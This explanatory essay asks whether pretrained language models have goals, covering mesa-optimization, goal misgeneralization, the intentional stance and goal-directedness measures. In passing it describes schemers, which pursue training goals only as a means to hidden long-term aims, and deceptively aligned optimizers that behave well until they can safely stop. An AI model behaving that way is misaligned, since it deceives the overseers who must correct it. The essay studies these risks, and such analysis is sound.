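# Whether a pretrained language model has an objective at all

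## What pretraining does and what it leaves open

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Today's language models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, they run the network over enormous quantities of existing text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are pretrained language models that have been trained further.

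Writers on AI risk have long asked what goal training would leave inside a system. For a chess program, the obvious candidate is winning. A pretrained language model outputs probabilities, and it is less clear that it has a goal at all. It might have an aim that those probabilities serve, such as predicting well. It might have no aim, or its apparent aims might come from the people and characters whose text it continues. Researchers disagree about which of these is right, and some of the disagreement comes from imprecise descriptions of the training.

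### Predicting text

The pieces of text, called tokens, are words or parts of words, often with a neighbouring space attached. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers becomes 27 tokens, three of them for *Trägheit* ("inertia"). The network receives a sequence of tokens, called the context, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the textbook's simplified example, with a vocabulary of four tokens, the network assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that" after the context "So long and thanks for".

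Formally, a language model is "simply a conditional distribution" over next tokens given the earlier ones (Andreas, 2022, *Language Models as Agent Models*). This definition does not include a goal. A table of how often each word follows another also meets it, and nobody would look for a goal in the table. So if a large neural network has a goal, the goal must come from how the network computes its probabilities or from how it behaves.

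Pretraining scores the network with the next-token loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next in the real text. With base-2 logarithms, a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of −log₂ 0.25 = 2 bits, a probability of 0.5 gives 1 bit, and a probability of 1 gives 0. The probabilities of the wrong tokens affect the loss only indirectly, by reducing the probability left for the right one.

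Average cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the real frequencies of the next token, so overconfidence raises it. Suppose one token follows a context three times in four and another token follows the rest of the time. A network that gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 has an average loss of about 0.81 bits. A network that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of about 1.67 bits, because its loss is very high whenever the second token appears.

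The training program averages the loss over a batch of text, then works backwards through the network to find whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that average. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch. This procedure is called gradient descent. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

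A prediction made in pretraining never changes the text that follows, which will matter for questions about goals. Jurafsky and Martin explain that after each prediction, the training program supplies the correct token, whatever the network predicted, before the network predicts the next one. The prediction affects only the weights, through the loss.

### Running the finished network

To generate text, a program samples from the network. It draws a token at random according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the network again, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end. In the textbook's example, if the program draws "all" after "So long and thanks for", the next run gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

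Whoever runs the model can also sharpen or flatten the probabilities by dividing the network's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. In the four-token example, a temperature of 0.1 raises the leading token's probability from 0.44 to 0.95, and a temperature of 100 brings all four probabilities to about 0.25. The same weights can therefore produce nearly fixed or nearly random text.

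Some of what looks like the model's behaviour is determined outside the network. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends that anyone describing a language-model system specify its tools, surrounding software and rule for picking tokens, as well as its pretraining objective. One example is GeneGPT, which connects Codex, an older OpenAI model, to online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark on which language models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. In a system like this, some tokens trigger actions and the results come back as new context, so next-token prediction can carry out a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. If the whole system behaves as though it had a goal, showing that the goal is in the weights requires a further argument.

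A base model is a network that has gone through pretraining and no further training. It continues text, which may not be what the user wanted. Jurafsky and Martin cite a failure from early work with OpenAI's GPT models, in which a model asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old produced another request, for an explanation of gravity. That output is useless as an answer but quite plausible as the next line in a list of exercises.

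Fine-tuning covers all the training that comes after pretraining. Jurafsky and Martin describe three common kinds:

- Developers train the network on instructions paired with good responses. The criterion is still next-token prediction, applied only to the response.
- They show it pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and adjust the weights to make the preferred response more probable.
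- They use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever output earned a high score, on problems with checkable answers such as mathematics.

In the second and third kinds of training, the criterion is no longer how closely the model matches text that already existed. A fine-tuned assistant has therefore been shaped by several criteria in turn, and a finding about it may not hold for the base model it started as.

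Base models and assistants differ less sharply in behaviour than in training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) note in *The Persona Selection Model* that a base model can already serve as a rudimentary assistant. Earlier researchers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, and the network continued the pattern. Marks and colleagues describe the Assistant as a character in the text, which is a very different kind of thing from the network that produces the text.

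### Being optimised for something and optimising for something

The training program calculates the loss by comparing the network's output with the true next token. The network's input is the preceding tokens and does not include the loss, which affects the network only by changing its weights during training. Jurafsky and Martin describe eight steps in answering a user's question to a chatbot, from assembling the prompt to stopping at the final token, and none of them calculates a loss. In ordinary use, a new conversation usually has no true next token to compare the output against.

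The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* makes the same observation about reinforcement learning, where the word "reward" suggests a dog working for biscuits. The essay instead compares training to selective breeding, in which someone asks a hundred dogs to sit and breeds only the ones that do. This eventually produces a dog that sits on command, although no dog was ever given a biscuit. The comparison is imperfect, since gradient descent adjusts one network step by step and does not choose among a hundred, but it correctly shows that the score shapes what the system becomes and is not something the system is given.

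A network that never receives its loss could still aim to predict well. For instance, it might contain machinery that estimates how good various candidate predictions are and selects the best, and gradient descent would tend to preserve this machinery if it lowered the loss. But since the network never receives its loss, we can't infer that it pursues low loss merely from the fact that developers trained it for that.

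Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the usual form of the distinction between what a system is optimised to do and what it optimises for, "if it optimizes for anything at all". In their example, a bottle cap is optimised for keeping water in a bottle because a designer searched among possible shapes for one that would do so, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. They reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that internally searches through options for those that score well on a criterion represented inside it. They say image classifiers are optimised for low error but in general do no optimising of their own. Where a trained network does run such a search, they call its criterion the mesa-objective, and they state that a network need not have one.

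They also offer an analogy with evolution, but warn that it would not survive close scrutiny. Natural selection favoured reproductive success in both plants and humans. Most organisms, including plants, don't try to achieve anything and only carry out inherited routines. Humans pursue goals, but those goals are largely their own, and some people choose not to have children.

The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* uses evolution as a counterexample to the common inference that if training selects systems for X, the resulting system will optimise X. It also points out that if the goal in every training environment happens to be the only red object, selecting systems that reach the goal equally selects systems that reach red objects. The score alone is then not enough to tell which of the two the system has learned to reach.

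That essay is about reinforcement learning. A later note limits its scope to one family of methods, but adds that a similar lesson applies to the updates that loss signals provide. Critics have replied that a simple training algorithm can produce a network that learns to run a more elaborate one, possibly one that does pursue the reward. The reply seems correct. It weakens the case for confidently denying that a trained network pursues its training criterion as much as the original argument weakens the case for confidently asserting it, so the criterion does not settle the question.

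Knowing the training criterion is still informative. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) studies language models through the task they were trained to do, and discusses specific ways next-word prediction influences their behaviour. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) objects to reducing the models to that task, because although engineers build them using next-token prediction, they also tell users jokes and give them advice. The two positions are compatible, since a training task can influence a system's behaviour in many ways without being something the system is trying to do.

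### The question in three forms

The question of whether a pretrained model has an objective combines several questions. One is whether the network contains a goal, meaning a represented criterion that its computation uses to choose an output. Another is whether the model's behaviour fits a goal closely enough that knowing the goal helps predict what the model will do. The essay *Utility ≠ Reward*, adapted from a 2019 talk about the work of Hubinger and colleagues, distinguishes these internal and behavioural approaches to a system's objectives.

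Whether a system's behaviour fits a goal and whether it runs a search internally are questions that can have different answers. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, a bottle cap's behaviour perfectly fits the goal of behaving like a bottle cap. Anything fits a goal of that kind, so stating it is uninformative. A network might also run a real search in some narrow part of its computation while its overall behaviour follows no goal that anyone could usefully state.

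Even if a pretrained model has goals, it may have more than one. Andreas trained a small network on an invented encyclopedia whose authors held conflicting beliefs. Each article the network generated could be matched to a type of author, but the articles contradicted one another. He denies that the network as a whole is an agent with something to communicate, although it can imitate one. This is a toy example, and real text is far messier, but it shows how a network can produce writing that seems to come from a person with definite views, even though the network has no single set of views.

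*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) lists several things that a very capable pretrained model could turn out to be, including a generative model of token transitions, an agent that minimises its own next-token loss, and a predictive model of the world. All three could in principle reach the same low loss on the same text, so the definition of pretraining does not determine which one it produces. The paper concentrates on the predictive model of the world, but treats which kind to expect as a question that needs separate argument.

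The answer matters in practice in new situations, where the differences would show. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may go to the door or to something red, and its training is consistent with both. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* describes a real case, which Langosco and colleagues found in a video game called CoinRun. They trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand side, then moved the coin to the left. The agent kept going right. It could be described as having the goal of reaching the right-hand side, or as having no goal and only a habit of moving right. Both descriptions predict the same behavior on those levels, but they would predict different behavior on a level where reaching the right-hand side required going left for a while.

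Forecasts about advanced AI often ask which goal a system has without first asking whether it has one. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares two kinds of system that training might produce. One aims at whatever the selection process favours, while the other, a "schemer", does so only as a means to some long-term goal of its own. In its account, training might favour both because a single goal that applies in every context is simple. If a network does have one stable goal, forecasters can expect it to pursue that goal in situations its training didn't cover. If the network is a collection of rules that each work over a limited range, forecasters need to know which rules a new situation will trigger, and if the goals belong to characters in the text, they need to know which character the context will call up.

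## What the term "mesa-objective" means

A goal that training leaves inside a network is usually called a "mesa-objective", a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019. Their definition is narrower than much of the term's later use. Many trained networks fall outside it, which the 2019 paper allows for.

### The 2019 definitions

*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans, policies or strategies, using a criterion "explicitly represented within the system". A program that lists the routes through a maze, measures each one and takes the shortest is an optimizer. A robot that follows the left-hand wall may also get out, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't compare routes.

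Gradient descent is an optimizer by this definition, since it searches for weights that give a low loss. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and they call the training objective, which is its search criterion, the base objective. If the trained network is also an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" being their opposite of "meta"), and its search criterion is the mesa-objective. Training produces this criterion without a programmer specifying it, and the criterion only has to lead to good results on the training data.

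The paper's example is TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning agent designed to plan by searching a tree of possible future states. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently flexible network could learn a similar procedure without being designed to use one.

Whether something is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, as Hubinger and colleagues show with their bottle cap example. A table that lists a move for every chess position, copied from a program that finds its moves by search, would play exactly as the program does, but only the program would be an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues say explicitly that a model that learns a separate output for every input can never be a mesa-optimizer. So nobody can establish a mesa-objective just by watching what a system does.

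The maze example in "Risks from Learned Optimization" is easy to misread because it describes only behaviour. An agent is trained in mazes with red doors, then tested in mazes with blue doors. The paper calls the agent "robustly aligned" with the training objective if it still reliably reaches the doors, and "pseudo-aligned" if it reliably reaches red objects instead. A footnote adds that the agent might do neither. An agent whose only learned rule is to turn towards red pixels would also end up at the red objects, but it would have no mesa-objective by the paper's definition.

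In the comparison with evolution, natural selection is the base optimizer and humans are the mesa-optimizers. Humans care about food, resources, community and mating, which used to correlate with reproducing. Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons why evolution didn't make humans care directly about spreading their genes: early humans couldn't observe DNA, and a child who cared only about that would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

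The term is hard to apply even to humans. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked Hubinger whether Filan himself was a mesa-optimizer. Filan pointed out that he jumps at loud noises, follows his calendar and cooks when he is hungry, mostly without comparing long plans. Hubinger replied that people clearly search some of the time, but that he couldn't state Filan's mesa-objective, and he called humans a "relatively non-central" example.

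### What later usage dropped

Three qualifications in the 2019 paper have not travelled as well as the word.

A trained model may have no mesa-objective at all. Hubinger and colleagues use the neutral term "learned algorithm" for whatever training produces, because it may or may not be an optimizer. A network trained on tic-tac-toe, for instance, doesn't need to learn to search, because simple rules are enough to play perfectly. They also admit that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. This, along with the difficulty of reading a network's internals, makes it hard to check whether a given model is an optimizer.

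*Risks from Learned Optimization* uses "mesa-optimizer" to mean a whole network that runs an optimization algorithm, not a small agent that has formed inside the network. Finding a search process in one part of a network therefore doesn't establish that the network is a mesa-optimizer.

Hubinger and colleagues make the remaining qualification in a footnote. They worry ultimately about optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and they assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective. They consider this assumption reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. The paper therefore doesn't establish that a network that searches will have a coherent goal, and shouldn't be cited for that claim.

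Some later texts also add to the term's meaning. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes mesa-optimization as a learned optimizer whose objective diverges from the training objective. The 2019 terminology doesn't require divergence, so a mesa-optimizer can be robustly aligned. The popular essay *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* explains the idea through the human sex drive, and says evolution had no reason to make its author "mesa-optimize" for anything but sex. The illustration works, but it reduces the 2019 paper's list of things humans care about to one drive, and readers may come away expecting every mesa-optimizer to have only one drive.

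### What "the mesa-objective of this model" takes for granted

Hubinger and colleagues also express the relation between the two objectives in a pair of equations. With B for the training objective, M for the mesa-objective, θ for the network's weights and π for a policy, they amount to this:

θ* = the θ that maximises the average of B(π(θ))

π(θ) = the π that maximises the average of M(π, θ)

In the first line, training picks the weights θ* whose policy scores best on the training objective B. For a language model, B would be minus the next-token loss. In the second line, a network with given weights follows the policy that scores best on its own objective M. Training depends on M only through the policy that M produces, so the two objectives can differ. The second line is an explicit assumption that the network works out the best policy for its objective, and it is informative only if the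 network really does something like that. For any policy, even a lookup table's, someone could write down an M afterwards that the policy maximises.

So the phrase "the mesa-objective of this model" presupposes four things:

- The network searches.
- The search uses a criterion stored in the network.
- The criterion is the same from one input to the next.
- The criterion governs the output.

A system can fail any one of these and satisfy the other three.

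A thermostat stores a target temperature, which stays the same from day to day and determines when the heating comes on. It compares each temperature reading with the target and acts on the difference, without searching through alternative actions.

Natural selection acts on enormous numbers of variants, and their success in reproducing determines which ones remain, but no part of the process stores a measure of fitness. Taken literally, the 2019 definition therefore excludes evolution, the paper's own example of a base optimizer.

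A researcher who finds a stored quantity can also misinterpret it. On AXRP, Filan described a badly written maze program with a variable named "my_utility", which measures path length, and a function named "my_maximizer", which actually minimises. Someone who read only the names would conclude that the program looks for long paths, but it finds the shortest one. Hubinger answered that the mesa-objective is the negative of the stored function. To identify the criterion, a researcher therefore has to know how the search uses the stored quantity.

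A phone's route planner runs a real search that determines the route on the screen, but its criterion changes with the request. It scores routes by the time to the airport for one user and by the time to the hospital for the next. Nothing in the program scores routes by a single objective such as serving whoever is asking. The equations above don't distinguish varying criteria from a constant one, because M scores whole policies, and averaging over all possible requests combines any number of separate criteria into one M. Hubinger seems to accept criteria that vary. When Filan asked about someone who plans to play Go and then plans moves within the game, Hubinger described a single optimizer "optimizing for different things at different points". For a system like that, "the mesa-objective" has to be specified for a particular time or context.

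A network can search using a criterion that doesn't govern its output. For example, a network that predicts beginners' chess moves might search for the strongest move, using the same standard in every position, and treat the result as one of several clues to what a beginner will play. Its output would often be a poor move, so anyone who expected the network to play to win would be wrong.

Forecasts about new situations depend most on the objective staying constant and controlling the output. The definition of an optimizer includes neither requirement. The definition of a mesa-objective adds control of the output, because it makes the objective the criterion that selects outputs. Constancy has to come from the footnote's assumption that search yields coherent objectives.

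### The dispute over search

Hubinger defended the search requirement in the same interview. He argued that two networks could behave identically on all the training data, one by searching for actions that meet a criterion and the other by applying a large set of heuristics. They may still behave very differently in new situations. Which of them training produces depends on its inductive biases, meaning its tendency to produce some networks rather than others that fit the data equally well. Those biases act on the networks' internals, so estimating how likely training is to produce an optimizer requires specifying what an optimizer looks like inside.

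Filan objected that gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour, and that researchers could say very little about networks' internals. Hubinger agreed with both points. He said he had "no idea" how often trained networks were mesa-optimizers, though he guessed that most networks of the time were not. He gave OpenAI Five, a group of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, as an example of a capable system that probably lacked a mesa-objective. He suspected that the agents consisted mainly of heuristics, and that they looked as though they were trying to win because training had selected heuristics that led to wins.

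I think Hubinger's argument establishes that internals matter. It doesn't establish that search is the internal feature to look for.

Filan gave the example of a lookup table that holds every output of a dangerous optimizer. The table would not be a mesa-optimizer, but it would presumably do just as much harm. Hubinger replied that training is very unlikely to find such a table, since it would be enormous and would have to hold the right responses to situations that never came up in training. This is a good reply about lookup tables, but it is weaker when applied to a compact set of rules that steers well without searching.

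Abram Demski had raised that kind of case in *Selection vs Control*, an essay responding to the 2019 work. The essay divides optimization into two clusters, selection and control. A selection process generates and evaluates candidates one after another, and only the final choice counts. A control process has one attempt, and each action changes which actions are possible next. The 2019 definition covers selection but not control.

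Demski's main example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which corrects its course using sensor readings and may keep a simple model of where the target is. If it computes its steering from a formula and never compares plans, it has no goal in the 2019 sense, even though it represents an objective and works towards it. Demski isn't sure how actual missiles compute their steering. Plants achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings without any apparent representation of a target. A chess program belongs to both clusters, because it controls the course of a game by searching through moves. Demski thinks systems start to resemble agents somewhere before the stage of the chess program.

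Demski calls learned selection "mesa-search" and learned control "mesa-control", and expects them to fail differently. A learned controller might push hard towards something harmful, but it would not explicitly plan to behave well only until it could safely stop doing so. Demski is tentative about these claims, and allows that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system.

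In a later essay, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski argues that the most useful definition of a mesa-optimizer doesn't require explicit search, because safety methods must also prevent systems that meet a weaker definition if they cause similar problems. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* adds that the problem remains even if the assumptions behind the 2019 arguments fail, since those arguments were only illustrations. Both points are sound safety advice, since the aim there is to overlook nothing dangerous. They are less helpful for working out what a particular network contains, because the broader the definition, the less the systems that meet it have in common.

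By 2022 several researchers were using a definition that doesn't refer to a model's internals. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe a learned program that "competently pursues an undesired goal". Such a program gives good results in training and bad results in new situations, even though its designers specified the training objective correctly. The word "competently" distinguishes this from ordinary failure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why the distinction matters, using the example of a system that plans with one learned model of what will happen and another of what is desirable. Better predictions make the system more competent, but if its model of what is desirable is wrong, they can also make it better at reaching the wrong goal.

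Behavioural evidence for a goal is easy to overstate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says the CoinRun agent "in fact learns" the goal of going to the end of the level, although a habit of moving right would explain the same behaviour.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* also proposes an intermediate definition. Its "internally-represented goals" include explicit learned models of reward and implicit representations that play a similar role in networks that do no explicit planning. Under this definition, something inside the network must correspond to the goal, but the network need not perform search.

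### Applying the definitions to a text predictor

If having an objective requires search, then whether a language model has one depends on how it computes its output, and it may not have one. A model doesn't qualify just because its text sounds purposeful, or because it scores each token in its vocabulary and a program then picks from the high scorers. An image classifier scores its labels in the same way without being an optimizer. The scores are the network's output, and a search would have to take place in the computation that produces them. This definition has two drawbacks. Researchers need to understand that computation before they can apply the definition, and it excludes a network that steers a conversation skilfully using only rules.

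Demski's idea of control fits pretraining badly, because the text that follows is already fixed and a prediction cannot affect it. It fits generation better, because each sampled token becomes part of the next input. A model that brought every conversation back to one subject, however the user tried to change it, would be a controller in Demski's sense whether or not it searched. The definition would therefore capture behaviour that users would notice and care about. But a controller need not represent its target, so an observer has to infer the target from behaviour, and Demski concedes that more than one answer may fit.

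Internally represented goals pose a different difficulty for a network trained on human writing. When the network continues a homesick sailor's letter, it may well represent the sailor's wish to go home, and that representation will affect the words it predicts. For the length of the letter, the representation plays part of the role of a goal. Whether it counts as a goal of the network depends on how strictly one reads "analogous role". On a strict reading, the criterion must again be constant and govern the output.

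The behavioural definition is the easiest to test, since it requires only prompts and outputs, and it applies to models whose internals nobody understands. But it also attributes goals very easily. By this definition, a model that competently continues a sales pitch is pursuing a sale, and the same model is pursuing a refund when it continues the customer's complaint. Saying that the model pursues whatever the text calls for covers both cases, but would also describe almost any good predictor. Applying the definition to a language model therefore requires a way to distinguish a goal that helps predict what the model will do from one that merely restates what it did.

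## When describing a system by a goal says something about it

A system's behavioural objective is the objective it appears to be maximising, judging only by its behaviour and not by what goes on inside. Hubinger and colleagues defined it as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning methods look for a reward that would explain a record of behaviour. But for any behaviour, there is some reward that fits it, as the bottle cap example showed. Saying that a language model has a behavioural objective therefore tells us nothing about it unless further conditions limit which rewards count.

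### Rewards that fit everything

Any system earns the highest possible reward if the reward is 1 for doing what it actually does in each situation and 0 for doing anything else. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground, which maximises a reward of this kind.

Rohin Shah used this observation against a common argument about advanced AI. Theorems show that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the average value of some utility function, a function that scores each outcome. Some writers inferred that a capable AI, being consistent, would pursue goals. Shah replied that the inference fails because any policy, including the twitching creature's, maximises some utility function.

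A language model needs a slightly different construction, because a program samples its tokens at random. With an ordinary reward, a policy can always do best by choosing the highest-scoring token every time, which is not how a sampled model behaves. The construction therefore adds a bonus for randomness. For a given context, let p be the network's own probabilities for the next token, and let q be any policy for choosing that token. The reward for a token is log p(token | context). The bonus is the entropy of q, which is zero if q always picks the same token and highest if q picks every token equally often. The total score of q is:

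Σ q(token) log p(token | context) − Σ q(token) log q(token) = −KL(q‖p)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) measures how far q departs from p. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is p.

Suppose there are two tokens, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, which the rest of this discussion also uses, four policies score as follows:

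| Policy q | Average reward | Entropy bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | −0.22 | 0 | −0.22 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | −0.36 | 0.33 | −0.04 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.92 | 0.69 | −0.22 |

Always choosing the likelier token earns the most reward but no bonus. An even split earns the largest bonus, but compared with the network's own policy, it loses more reward than it gains in bonus. Only the network's policy reaches the maximum total, which is zero. The same holds for whole documents, because the divergence over a document is the sum of the average divergences at each token. If the bonus is multiplied by the sampling temperature, the best policy is the one the model follows at that temperature.

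This derivation holds wherever p came from. A network with random weights maximises its own version of this reward perfectly, even though its probabilities have little to do with real text, and it still does so after trillions of tokens of pretraining. Its next-token loss falls greatly during pretraining because that loss compares the network with text that people wrote, while the constructed reward compares the network only with itself.

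Finding this reward in a new context requires running the network there and copying its probabilities, so the reward can't be used to predict anything the network hasn't already output.

### Goals as useful predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a condition that excludes such rewards. He holds that we have good reason to attribute goals to a thing when doing so helps us predict what it will do. He calls this approach the intentional stance, in which we treat the thing "as if it were a rational agent" that acts on its beliefs and desires. We can also predict a thing by applying physics to what it is made of (the physical stance) or by assuming that it works as its designer intended (the design stance).

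*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A goal is a much better description of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program, whose policy network plays at a high level even without tree search. Describing the network mechanically takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at go" is short and predicts a good deal.

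The intentional stance doesn't require an internal search, so a goal can be informative about a system that has no mesa-objective.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argued that goals of this kind are as real as other patterns, and not only convenient fictions. On his account, data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than a bit-by-bit copy. He used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules about their neighbours. One arrangement of five cells, the glider, travels diagonally across the grid. Someone who recognises a glider can predict that it will be 25 cells further along after 100 steps, without working out the state of any cell, and will be wrong only if something gets in its way. Dennett held that beliefs and desires are patterns in behaviour in the same sense. He also accepted that two people may find different patterns in the same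 behaviour, each with its own errors, and that there may be no deeper fact about which of them is right.

The self-copying rewards fail this test. Each is at least as long as the record of behaviour it copies, so it compresses nothing.

People who work with language models take the intentional stance all the time. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who decides that Google's Gemini is confused because it thinks the project uses one Python package tool when it uses another. The programmer adds a line to the prompt, expecting this to fix the problem, and often it does. This prediction is useful, but it concerns a fine-tuned assistant and a single task. It doesn't show that the same beliefs and goals would explain what the model does on a different task.

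### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They describe a system as a device by giving a rule that maps its inputs to its outputs, and as an agent by giving a utility function and assuming that the system usually takes the best available action. They then ask how probable each kind of description makes the observed behaviour. If M_d is the probability averaged over all the device descriptions under consideration, M_g is the average over the agent descriptions, and the observer starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives:

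P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

Both averages are weighted. In the most general version, a description ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. A reward copied from a long record of behaviour takes a very long description, so it gets almost no weight, which keeps the method from being trivial.

They tried it on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and to what was directly in front of it, which still allowed about 10^14 different rules. An agent had one of the four balloons as its goal. The numbers below are the negative natural logarithm of each path's probability, so lower is better.

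| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heading for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, the gap of about 6.9 means odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The roundabout path also looks like an agent's, because the balloon was hard to reach and a device would seldom have got there. A simple reaction explains the wall-follower's path far better than a desire to avoid walls, which someone watching might attribute to it.

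The path with a change of destination is the most relevant to language models. The agent description scored 30.3 only because the method allowed the agent to change goals. When the agent had to keep one goal, the score was 92.1, worse than the 64.5 for the device description. So the path counts as purposeful only if the agent may change goals, and the calculation adds just a small penalty for each change.

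The method compares two kinds of description without checking whether either is any good, so its result can mislead if read too literally. For the random path, it gave a probability of 0.92 that the triangle was a device. But assuming that each of the four moves was equally likely would have scored 138.6, better than either description.

The choice of weights also matters. If the devices include every possible computer program, one of them is a program that reads in a goal and works out the best actions. Any agent can then be described as a device by adding the length of that program to the description, and the added length stays the same however long anyone watches the agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting computing time as well as length, but they don't count the time their agents spend planning, so almost anything might then look like an agent. They propose squaring the agents'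 weights to compensate. This is a reasonable fix, but other fixes would give different answers, and they call the resulting probability subjective.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same idea of Dennett's but measures goal-directedness by degree instead of sorting systems into two kinds. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much assuming a goal improves predictions of a system's actions over chance.

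To calculate it, a researcher first chooses which variables are the system's decisions and which outcomes its utility might depend on. The next step is to work out how a system with that utility would act. Assuming perfect play would exclude clumsy agents, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success and, for each one, take the most random policy that achieves it. For a single decision, these policies have the form:

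π_β(action | situation) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action)

When β is 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the policy comes closer to always taking the best action. MEG then uses whichever β predicts the system best:

MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [log π_β(action | situation) − log(1/n)]

Here n is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the system's decisions, and the average is over what the system really does.

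Their worked example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting β is log 2, which predicts that the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average log probability is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log ½ = −0.69 for choosing at random. The MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

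A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, finds it half the time. No β predicts its behaviour better than chance, so its MEG for cheese is 0. But if the researcher treats the direction of travel as the outcome of interest, a utility of +1 for going left predicts the same behaviour perfectly, and the score is 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any measure of this kind has to rule out utilities that merely fit the behaviour after the fact. MEG does so by letting the researcher leave the system's own actions out of the outcomes. They also mention the alternative of penalising complicated utilities, which is in effect what Orseau and colleagues do.

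Doubling a utility or adding a constant to it doesn't change the MEG score. The score is zero for a system that acts at random, and for any outcome the system can't influence. A mouse that avoided the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, because MEG measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident, whether the mouse seeks the cheese or avoids it.

When the utility is unknown, a program can search a class of utilities for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested both the known reward and this search in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares where an agent has to reach a goal square by crossing along the edge of a cliff, while a wind sometimes blows it towards the drop. An optimal agent scored 37.8 for the true reward. They then made the task easier by widening the goal, and the score for the true reward fell to 21.4 with two goal squares and 16.8 with three,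 then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. Doing well at an easier task is weaker evidence that an agent is trying to achieve the goal. When the program searched for the utility itself, the score stayed between 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility that rewarded only those squares described its behaviour better than the reward it was optimal for.

In another experiment, the agent made some of its moves at random. When one move in ten was random, the score for the true reward was only 2.4, although the best utility that the program found scored 26.1. The likely reason is that MEG models an agent as making mistakes that lose little utility more often than mistakes that lose a lot, while these random moves were as likely beside the cliff as anywhere else. Even a nearly optimal agent can therefore get a low score for the goal it really has if its errors don't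 follow that pattern.

### What a base model would need

Applying either measure to a base model requires first choosing what counts as an action, what counts as an outcome, and which utility functions to consider.

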